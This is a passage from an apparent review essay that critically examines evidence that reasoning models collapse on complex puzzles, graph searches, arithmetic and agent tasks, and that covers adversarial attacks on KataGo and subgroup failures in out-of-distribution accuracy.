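*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests more directly whether small errors compound. The experiment kept the number of disks at ten, shuffled their labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and required only the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, so a longer required answer was enough to produce a collapse without adding disks. A formula for the accumulation of small random errors fitted the accuracy curve.

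### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Apple's original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen points out that these have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people is solvable exactly when k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can serve at most five pairs.

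The later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs because the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. This wording understates the problem, since those puzzles have no solution. The paper's more substantial reply is that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. Even with two pairs, Claude in one attempt rejected legal moves as violations and then approved a solution that broke the rules.

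Lawsen also suggests that models received zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. This is hard to accept without seeing the answers, because models also call solvable puzzles impossible. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini several solvable versions without access to tools, including one with five pairs and a boat that holds three. It solved only trivial cases and sometimes declared the puzzle "logically impossible".

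Restricting the test to solvable puzzles greatly changed the results. In ten trials per setting, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, the setting in which the accuracy of the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with a three-person boat when there were four or, especially, five pairs.

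The 100-pair result is less impressive than its length makes it seem. With a boat for four, the solver can repeatedly send two pairs across and have one pair bring the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule at each crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead explain the peak at five pairs as a boundary between small puzzles and larger ones that have more solutions. But they count puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three among the easier ones, even though those are unsolvable by their own rule.

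### Solution length and difficulty

Apple's own results support Lawsen's objection, described in the previous section, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checkers Jumping puzzles that needed only tens of moves or fewer.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that size is not a valid way to compare different puzzles, and say they use it only to follow a model within a single puzzle. They suggest that models fail early on River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web and so in the training data. They did not have access to that data, so this is a guess. If it is right, the size at which models collapse depends partly on how familiar the puzzle is, and the curves do not measure reasoning ability alone.

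Lawsen also argued that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any correct one. A suitable program can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large case. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a much harder task than the one Apple scored. In the later version of the paper, the prompt asks only for a sequence of moves, although the puzzle description still gives the minimum number of moves as the goal.

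### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for a strong statistical result.

This shows that a model can express the right method and still fail to write out the steps it produces, but not that the model worked out the method itself. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so the model may have memorised a correct program. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand.

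A less familiar puzzle is a better test. Khan and colleagues gave two models a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, along with a tool for running Python code. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a flawed plan, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to a method that moves people in pairs, which worked. The comparison is a case study, and the solution has the simple repeating pattern described above. Still, o4-mini had to notice that its plan had failed and replace it, which is more than recalling a program.

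Tools also affect accuracy on a broader set of problems. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new puzzles and calculations, excluding any whose solution would exceed a model's output limit. Without tools, overall accuracy dropped by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5 mini and 44% for GPT-5 nano.

Whether to allow tools depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who needs a solved puzzle has no reason to forbid them. Apple wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure in its own text, so the ban makes sense. The result does not measure what the model can do with ordinary software.

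### Later systems on the same puzzles

In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, the model receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines what to do next, and it returns one move and the resulting position.

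MAKER then corrects errors by voting. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Before counting a vote, it discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers are more often wrong. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

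1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting each move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If the probability that a single answer is correct is p = 0.999, taking one answer per move would almost never solve a million-move puzzle. Accepting a move once it leads by two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long puzzles remain feasible. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

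While choosing a model, they also found that the error rate on an isolated move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Small models without reasoning training had error rates similar to those of reasoning models. Large Hanoi puzzles therefore seem to be difficult because the model must produce many moves in one text, not because any individual move is hard.

In MAKER, ordinary software splits up the task, carries the position from one call to the next and counts the votes. Apple gave the models it tested an algorithm in one experiment, but nothing outside the model tracked the position or corrected mistakes. MAKER's result therefore shows that a weak model can be part of a reliable system, but not that the model could write out the solution alone.

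Voting also fails if the model is usually wrong about some move. With p = 0.4, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such moves in Checkers Jumping. They gave the models a strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 of each colour.

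These errors had little to do with planning, since the models usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, like the disks in Hanoi, would help, but they did not test this. The difficult moves also differed between models, so they are not simply the hard parts of the puzzle.

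The LEAD method lets the model look ahead. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, it prompts for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the position before. It discards any run that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the next move by a vote across the remaining runs. The model often gets a move right as part of a longer run even if it gets that move wrong in isolation.

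With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 (323 moves). The models Apple tested had collapsed at four checkers of each colour, but they did not have LEAD. At the largest size, GPT-5.2 used about 44 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 0.6 million when it generated each move only once.

### From collapse to a "fundamental barrier"

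Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. A collapse alone is weak evidence for such a barrier, because it could also come from compounding errors, miscopied letters or an unfamiliar puzzle, and the later experiments found signs of each. Gemini's success with two-person boats also suggests that the collapse at three pairs was a limit of particular models.

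AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is difficult to reconcile with a general barrier. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, and solving one usually takes many dependent steps, so models that could only repeat patterns from their training data should not have been able to do it. These systems were newer than the ones Apple tested, so their results do not show that the 2025 models had no such limit. But the barrier was supposed to apply to reasoning models in general, and they have now gone well beyond the point where it should have stopped them.

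The mathematical results do not refute the narrower claim that a model working alone in a single text cannot reliably carry out thousands of exact steps. Mathematicians need only one correct proof from any number of attempts, whereas Apple averaged over every attempt. A proof is also more like Lawsen's short program than a list of moves, since a few lines can cover infinitely many cases. Newer models still had trouble with exact execution in 2026. GPT-5.2, running at low reasoning effort with the winning strategy in its prompt, often miscounted a long row of identical checkers at a few points in the puzzle.

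## Complexity thresholds in graphs, algebra and long agent tasks

The Apple puzzles are well known, their solutions are published, and several require long lists of moves. Other researchers have looked for similar collapses in randomly generated graphs, sums, and simulated worlds where an agent must track many objects. They found steep drops in performance on most of these tasks, but few of their experiments can distinguish a real threshold from compounding errors.

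### Searching graphs and planning proofs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to be sure of the first step. In one example, the start links to points 3 and 4, and the goal is point 6. One round of search reaches points 3 and 4 but doesn't show which to choose. A second round shows that only point 3 leads to the goal, so the lookahead is 2. A single chain has a lookahead of 1 however long it is, because there is only one possible first step.

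The older NLGraph benchmark is easy by this measure. Even its hard category has an average lookahead of at most 1.8, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 found correct paths in 99% and 96% of cases. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2 to 16 branches at the start, ten graphs for each combination. Accuracy fell to zero for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, R1 and o3-mini at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The reasoning models failed at larger lookaheads than the others. The larger o3, which the group tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of graphs with two branches and none with more.

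The group then turned the same graphs into proofs by replacing each link with a rule about invented properties, such as "Everyone that is rowzo is hatho". The model only had to name the next step of the proof. Accuracy fell sooner, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. With few branches, it levelled off at the accuracy expected from guessing, which is one half for two branches and one quarter for four.

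Three observations count against the idea that the models failed because they hit the output length limit. The API reports why each answer ended, and the reasoning models rarely hit the limit. Their answers also got shorter at large lookaheads. When the group listed the links of a chain in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect, although the required path was just as long. Truncation may still explain some failures at medium lookaheads, where answers hit the limit most often, and it affected V3 and GPT-4o more than the reasoning models.

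The ordering test also suggests that models can write out a long path but have trouble finding each next link in a long shuffled list. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link in the middle of the search, and in the other five it had missed one of the branches at the start. The rest of the search was usually correct, so a single mistake was enough to make R1 miss the path.

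As in the Tower of Hanoi, such slips can compound into a steep drop in accuracy without any threshold. A model that finds each link with 99% reliability would complete only 13% of 200-step paths, and with ten graphs per setting it would score zero about a quarter of the time. Longer lists probably also make each link harder to find, which would make the drop steeper. The group didn't measure accuracy per link at each size, so its results can't show whether there was also a threshold.

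To find out how often such hard problems arise in practice, the group measured lookahead in large real-world datasets. In both a knowledge graph and a pooled set of 24 other graph datasets, 99% of queries had a lookahead of 100 or less. Most queries would therefore be easy enough for these models, but a long tail would be too hard. These figures assume that every pair of points is equally likely to be queried, whereas real users may ask about closer or more distant pairs.

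In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length was 16 lines and the 75th percentile was 32, the same range in which accuracy collapsed on the artificial proofs. If a line of proof is comparable to a step of lookahead, as the group assumes, a quarter of real proofs lie beyond that range. The comparison is rough, because a long proof may involve little search. When the group asked models to find an error planted in a real proof, accuracy dropped sharply for longer proofs, but the models also reported errors in unaltered proofs.

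### Sums with many parts

Patil and colleagues tested seven models, from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, on sums of small products. All seven broke down between 20 and 30 products. Patil and colleagues conclude that the design of these models imposes a fixed limit on working memory, which making the model larger doesn't raise. In their account, a model has to hold all the products in working memory before it can add them.

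This is doubtful, because the prompt told the models to work step by step. A model can write down each product and keep a running total, so it never needs to hold 30 numbers at once. Such different models could also have failed at the same point because of the test itself. Patil and colleagues do not report a limit on answer length, but writing out 30 products and a running total might take around a thousand tokens, so a cap near that size would stop every model at about the same place.

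Another of their tests fits this suspicion. The models had to add the same number to itself up to 300 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku got every size right, apparently because it multiplied instead of adding, which also shortens the answer. Llama 3 failed from 25 repetitions onward. GPT-4o Mini failed at most of the larger sizes but scored 100% at 100 repetitions, perhaps because it used the same shortcut there. Success depended on the method a model used, so the number of terms alone does not determine where models fail.

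On other kinds of difficulty, the models began to fail at different points. When Patil and colleagues tested nested brackets, all seven models scored 100% up to four levels. At five levels, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped to 67%. The large Qwen3 model still scored 67% at seven levels, but dropped to 17% at eight.

Patil and colleagues state that each level had 50 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives the reported scores of 17% and 67%. One and four correct answers out of six would give those scores. Elsewhere they mention 50 problems for each kind of difficulty, which would be about six per level if spread over eight nesting levels. If the problems were divided this way, GPT-4o Mini's fall from a perfect score on four-step chains to zero on five-step chains rests on about four problems of each length. The evidence for a collapse on sums of products is stronger,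 because seven models all had perfect scores at twelve products and zero by 30. Errors compounding at a constant rate would almost never produce that pattern, though a cap on answer length could.

### Puzzles with strict validity checks

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports tests of six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, graph colouring, Rubik's Cube and three of the Apple puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than any model Apple tested. Each puzzle had at least five difficulty levels, set by features such as the number of disks or the length of the scramble. A program checked every answer against the puzzle's rules.

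The average pass rate across all puzzles fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the models differed widely. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 completed level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level 6, although it failed at low levels on several other puzzles.

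This experiment's design makes abrupt drops hard to avoid. The researchers recorded only a pass or a fail for each model, puzzle and level, so a single model's results on a single puzzle can't decline gradually. They also define the collapse threshold as the point of steepest decline, which even a smooth curve has. Their central hypothesis is that a model that truly reasons should decline gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse. But their formula for success on long puzzles is pⁿ, which they note leads to a sharp collapse. A model that follows the right method with occasional slips would therefore fail their test of true reasoning.

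The study also uses "collapse" for answers that were incomplete or that the checking program could not read. These made up nearly half of Kimi K2's results and almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. Formatting may explain some of them. In Sudoku, where models had to return the grid as a string of 81 characters, four of the six failed at every level, including the easiest.

Measuring difficulty in finer steps can reveal a more gradual decline. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports GPT-4o's accuracy on puzzles about rearranging items, where depth is the number of operations needed. Accuracy was 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and below 10% beyond depth 50. If the error rate per operation were constant, 78% at depth 10 would imply 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore fell faster than a constant error rate predicts, but it fell gradually over dozens of operations.

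### Agents that lose track of the world

An agent must keep track of how its actions have changed the world. Song and Cai suspected that this ability has a limit, beyond which a slightly harder task makes the agent fail completely. They built three simulated worlds and in each varied the state size, which is the amount of information the agent must track, and the state dependency, which is how strongly the validity of an action depends on that information.

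| World | The agent's task | What state size counts | What state dependency counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Move objects between rooms and containers in a set order | Rooms, containers and items | Conditions to meet for each subgoal |
| GraphNav | Reach a room through doors that may need keys or switches | Rooms, doors, keys and switches | Conditions that govern movement |
| ToolDAG | Run software tools that use one another's results | Variables in use | Inputs that a tool needs before it can run |

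The main experiment combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Song and Cai ran the agent 100 times for each of the 16 combinations, with a limit of 40 steps per run.

At every step, the agent called its language model three times. The first call read a written record of the world and chose an action. After the action, a second call updated the record. A third call checked the chosen action for errors but could not change it. Because the record had a fixed structure, it could be compared directly with the true state in the simulator.

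In StatefulPuzzle, an agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at size 20 or 40. At size 10, its success varied with the level of dependency. With GPT-4o mini, the drop came closer to size 20. In GraphNav, success fell as either size or dependency grew. ToolDAG was harder still, and dependency lowered success even at size 5. The main drops passed the test for a fall of more than 30 percentage points, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

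Errors compounding at a constant rate are a poor explanation for the StatefulPuzzle result. The agent succeeded in all 100 runs at size 5, so its true success rate there was very probably above 97%. If the number of chances to make a mistake grew in proportion to size, its success rate at size 20 would still be at least 88%, but it scored zero. However, the step limit stayed at 40 for every size, so some agents may have run out of steps if larger puzzles need more moves.

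### What fails first

To see how runs near the threshold went wrong, Song and Cai noted when each failed run had its first invalid action and when it lost the world state. They defined that loss as the first step where the record's average accuracy over the last few steps fell below half. They then compared the timing of the two events in every failed run that had both, which was between 61 and 88 runs for each combination of world and model.

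The record failed before the first invalid action in 71–78% of these runs, at the same step in 22–26%, and after it in at most 3%. The median gap was two steps in all three worlds and for both models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, the record was on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself. Accuracy declined similarly in the other combinations of model and world.

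These averages suggest individual runs varied widely. Two steps before the invalid action, the record was still 63–73% accurate on average, but in about half the runs it had already dropped below 50% by then. Some agents must have lost track much earlier than others, or recovered for a time.

The record fails before the actions do, which suggests that a bad record leads to bad actions but doesn't prove it. An agent can have many wrong entries in its record before it needs one of them, so the record would tend to fail first even if it didn't cause the bad actions. A stronger test would be to correct the record mid-run and see whether the agent then succeeds. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test in which they rewrote the history of a running total, and found that earlier mistakes lowered later accuracy.

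Song and Cai's choice of main environment also favoured their hypothesis. They piloted each environment with ten runs per level of dependency, and kept it for the main experiment only if both models showed a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. The bias is limited because the pilot varied dependency, while the largest drops in the main experiment came from state size. GraphNav and ToolDAG also showed steep declines, though they had not qualified in the pilot.

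The main grid is coarse, with each size double the one before. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, the threshold was at a size of about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached the threshold at a larger size than the larger GPT-4o did, although Song and Cai say that stronger models reach it later. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of where current agents would fail, or whether they would fail as suddenly.

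### Comparing the causes

Song and Cai present lost state as an alternative to the gradual accumulation of errors, which they expect to cause a smooth decline. The two are hard to separate because compounding errors can also produce a steep curve, and an agent's record usually goes wrong through a series of bad updates. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a diagnosis of failures in AI agents, draws a more useful distinction between failures where an early mistake enters the record and the agent later treats it as fact, and failures where the agent can no longer retain or find the information it needs. Telling them apart requires tracing the first wrong entry to its source, which an overall accuracy score for the record does not identify.

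*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of useless behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, which suggests that a full context window is not the only problem. They also varied greatly between runs of the same task, so task length alone does not determine when an agent fails.

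Output format is easier to test, because a researcher can record why each answer ended and whether a program could read it. Rameshkumar and colleagues recorded why answers ended and largely ruled out truncation for the reasoning models. The algebra results leave the question open, and the validity-constraint study counts unreadable answers as collapses. *World Model Science* (2026) handles a similar case more carefully. Its agents produced valid runs up to length 64 but none at 96 or beyond, and the paper treats this as a limit on what the experiment could measure, not as evidence about how errors spread.

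Training coverage is the hardest cause to examine in commercial models. Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning models fail on problems more complex than those in their training data, but they had no access to that data. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled training coverage directly by using RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B on artificial logic problems, each copy up to a different depth of proof. The copies trained on the deepest proofs, up to 12 or 14 steps, fell to chance at about three times that depth, and copies trained on shallower proofs failed at lower depths. The limit therefore depends at least partly on training, which counts against the idea that the model's design fixes it. However, deeper problems took more training steps to learn, so the copies also differed in how long they were trained.

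Including hard problems in the training data is not always enough, because the order of training also affects how far a model gets. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to name the next step of a proof without writing any working. The model reached 98% accuracy when they raised the maximum lookahead in stages to 256. When they used the full range from the start, with the same amount of computation, accuracy stalled at about 45%.

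### Whether narrow training caused the drops

The graph, algebra, validity-constraint and state-tracking experiments all tested finished models, and none compared a model before and after narrow training. They can therefore show that accuracy falls steeply as problems grow, but not that narrow training is the cause. The closest comparison is between R1 and V3 on the graph problems, where R1, the model with reasoning training, stayed accurate on harder problems than V3 did.

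Huang and colleagues come much closer to the comparison needed. They fine-tuned a slightly larger Qwen3 model on artificial proofs and then gave it eight general tests of language understanding. Its average score was between 63.4% and 64.2% at different stages of training, against 61.7% for the original model. It also stayed within one point of a copy trained for just as long on ordinary instructions. Training on artificial proofs therefore did no visible damage to the model's general abilities. However, 6% of the training examples were ordinary instructions, included to prevent forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show what training on proofs alone would have done.

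## Top-scoring models that fail on unusual inputs

Some of the strongest AI systems fail on inputs that a beginner would handle. These failures are evidence for premise 1, that narrow optimisation lowers performance on novel inputs, only if the narrow training caused them.

### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

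In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72%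 of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

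This is brittleness in the strict sense, because a ring is no harder for a competent player to defend than other groups. But the 97% measures how KataGo does against an opponent trained to find its worst positions, not how often it fails on unfamiliar positions in general. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although people had used KataGo since 2019.

### How far the defences helped

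In December 2022 KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo versions that had been trained much more on such positions. They also tried two defences of their own. First, they trained a defender and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups.

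| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
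| Vision transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences worked against the attacks used in training, and new attacks required more computation. A new adversary trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. None of the defences stopped every version of the ring attack, even though the differences between versions hardly matter to a human player.

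The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and reasoning may never explore certain positions. If they are right, narrow training is the cause, but nobody has tested this by training an equally strong program against varied opponents.

Wang and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after comparison when they tested attacks on earlier saved versions of KataGo. An attack that beat the final version also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack developed against that early version did not work well on the later ones. KataGo's weaknesses therefore changed during training, but the test does not show that it became more brittle overall.

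### Accuracy on the line

Go programs can face opponents who look for their weaknesses. An image classifier more often meets inputs that differ by accident, such as X-rays from another hospital. Here the main evidence is against a general trade-off. When researchers train many models on the same data, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it by the condition

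|Φ⁻¹(A_in(f)) − a·Φ⁻¹(A_out(f))| ≤ ε for every model f,

where A_in and A_out are the two accuracies, a is the slope of the relationship and ε is a small tolerance. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% into roughly 0, 1 and 2.

In most standard tests, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to perform better on other data, and the correlation is often strong. This suggests that raising in-distribution accuracy does not generally harm performance elsewhere. Among 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers, for instance, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between accuracy on the original hospitals' data and accuracy at a new hospital.

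Models can lose much of their accuracy on new data even when the slope is positive. If one model scores 90% on familiar data and 60% on new data, and another scores 95% and 65%, the slope is positive but both models lose 30 percentage points. The pattern also comes from comparing different models, so it cannot be used to predict how further training would affect any one of them.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports exceptions, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how training can produce such a reversal. One experiment used images of handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better in training than in testing. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but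 lower when many were. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels kept the relationship positive. This is fairly direct evidence that optimisation can do harm when models memorise errors, though the reversal also required a misleading feature in the data.

### Subgroups where better models do worse

An average over all new data can hide groups on which the usual pattern reverses. To find them, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset s of a chosen size S that minimises

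corr(A_in, A_out(s)) + λ(S − |s|)².

The first term is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New data | Share of new data in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Sketches | 6% |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | A new location | 25% |
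| Detecting tumours in tissue images | Two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Recognising objects | A different photo collection | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Other demographic groups | 50% |
| Detecting any abnormality in chest X-rays | A new hospital | 75% |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages come from the subsets in the table, where models that did better on average tended to do worse, which is a weaker finding than the best model coming last. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, although the correlation on the X-ray subset was −0.60.

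A model can do worse than another on three quarters of the X-rays and still do better overall. If it scores one point lower on those three quarters, a gain of more than three points on the remaining quarter gives it the higher average.

Since OODSelect searches for a reversal, it might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing subsets with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. The X-ray result was weaker but still held when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The chosen subsets are also not just the hardest cases, since the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

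The probable cause is spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A classifier might learn to associate a disease with a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the mark. Models that rely more on such a feature score higher on familiar data and lower on patients for whom the feature is a poor guide to the disease. In the X-ray data, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

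A developer who trains 1,800 models and keeps the one with the highest in-distribution score is optimising for that score, and may choose one that works worse for many new patients. However, the models differed in design, pretraining and settings, so the experiment doesn't show that training one model for longer or more narrowly would have the same effect. It is also unclear how common the problem is. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the paper's abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one.

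### Warning signs inside the network

In-distribution accuracy is sometimes a poor predictor of which model will handle new data well. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in neural networks' internal representations. They trained image classifiers of several designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and varied settings such as the learning rate. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on test images.

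The group then tested how well each network's features worked for classes it had never seen. They froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on the output of its second-to-last layer. Networks with almost the same test accuracy gave very different results.

That layer represents each image as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues describe the clouds with the formula

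N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)).

Here P is the number of classes, and N is roughly the number of dimensions needed to separate their clouds with a flat boundary. D, the effective dimension, reflects how many directions each cloud spreads in, and R is the cloud's spread relative to its distance from the centre. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network squeezes the clouds more than is useful for separating them.

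A low dimension (D) makes the training classes easier to separate, but the networks with low D and low Ψ did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation, where a network relies on a few features that suit its training classes. Untrained networks also have very high D, so a high value alone is not a good sign. The measure is useful for comparing trained networks of similar accuracy.

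The group tested this on 20 widely used network designs from a public library that offers two sets of weights for each. The newer weights always score higher on ImageNet, the large image collection on which both sets were trained. For most designs, the geometry predicted that the older weights would do better on other image datasets. Across nine such datasets, its predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though this figure appears to cover all 20 designs.

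The advantage of geometry is smaller than those percentages suggest. According to the published scores, always choosing the older weights, without examining the network, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, only seven fewer than the geometry. On the largest vision transformer, the geometry was right on one dataset out of nine.

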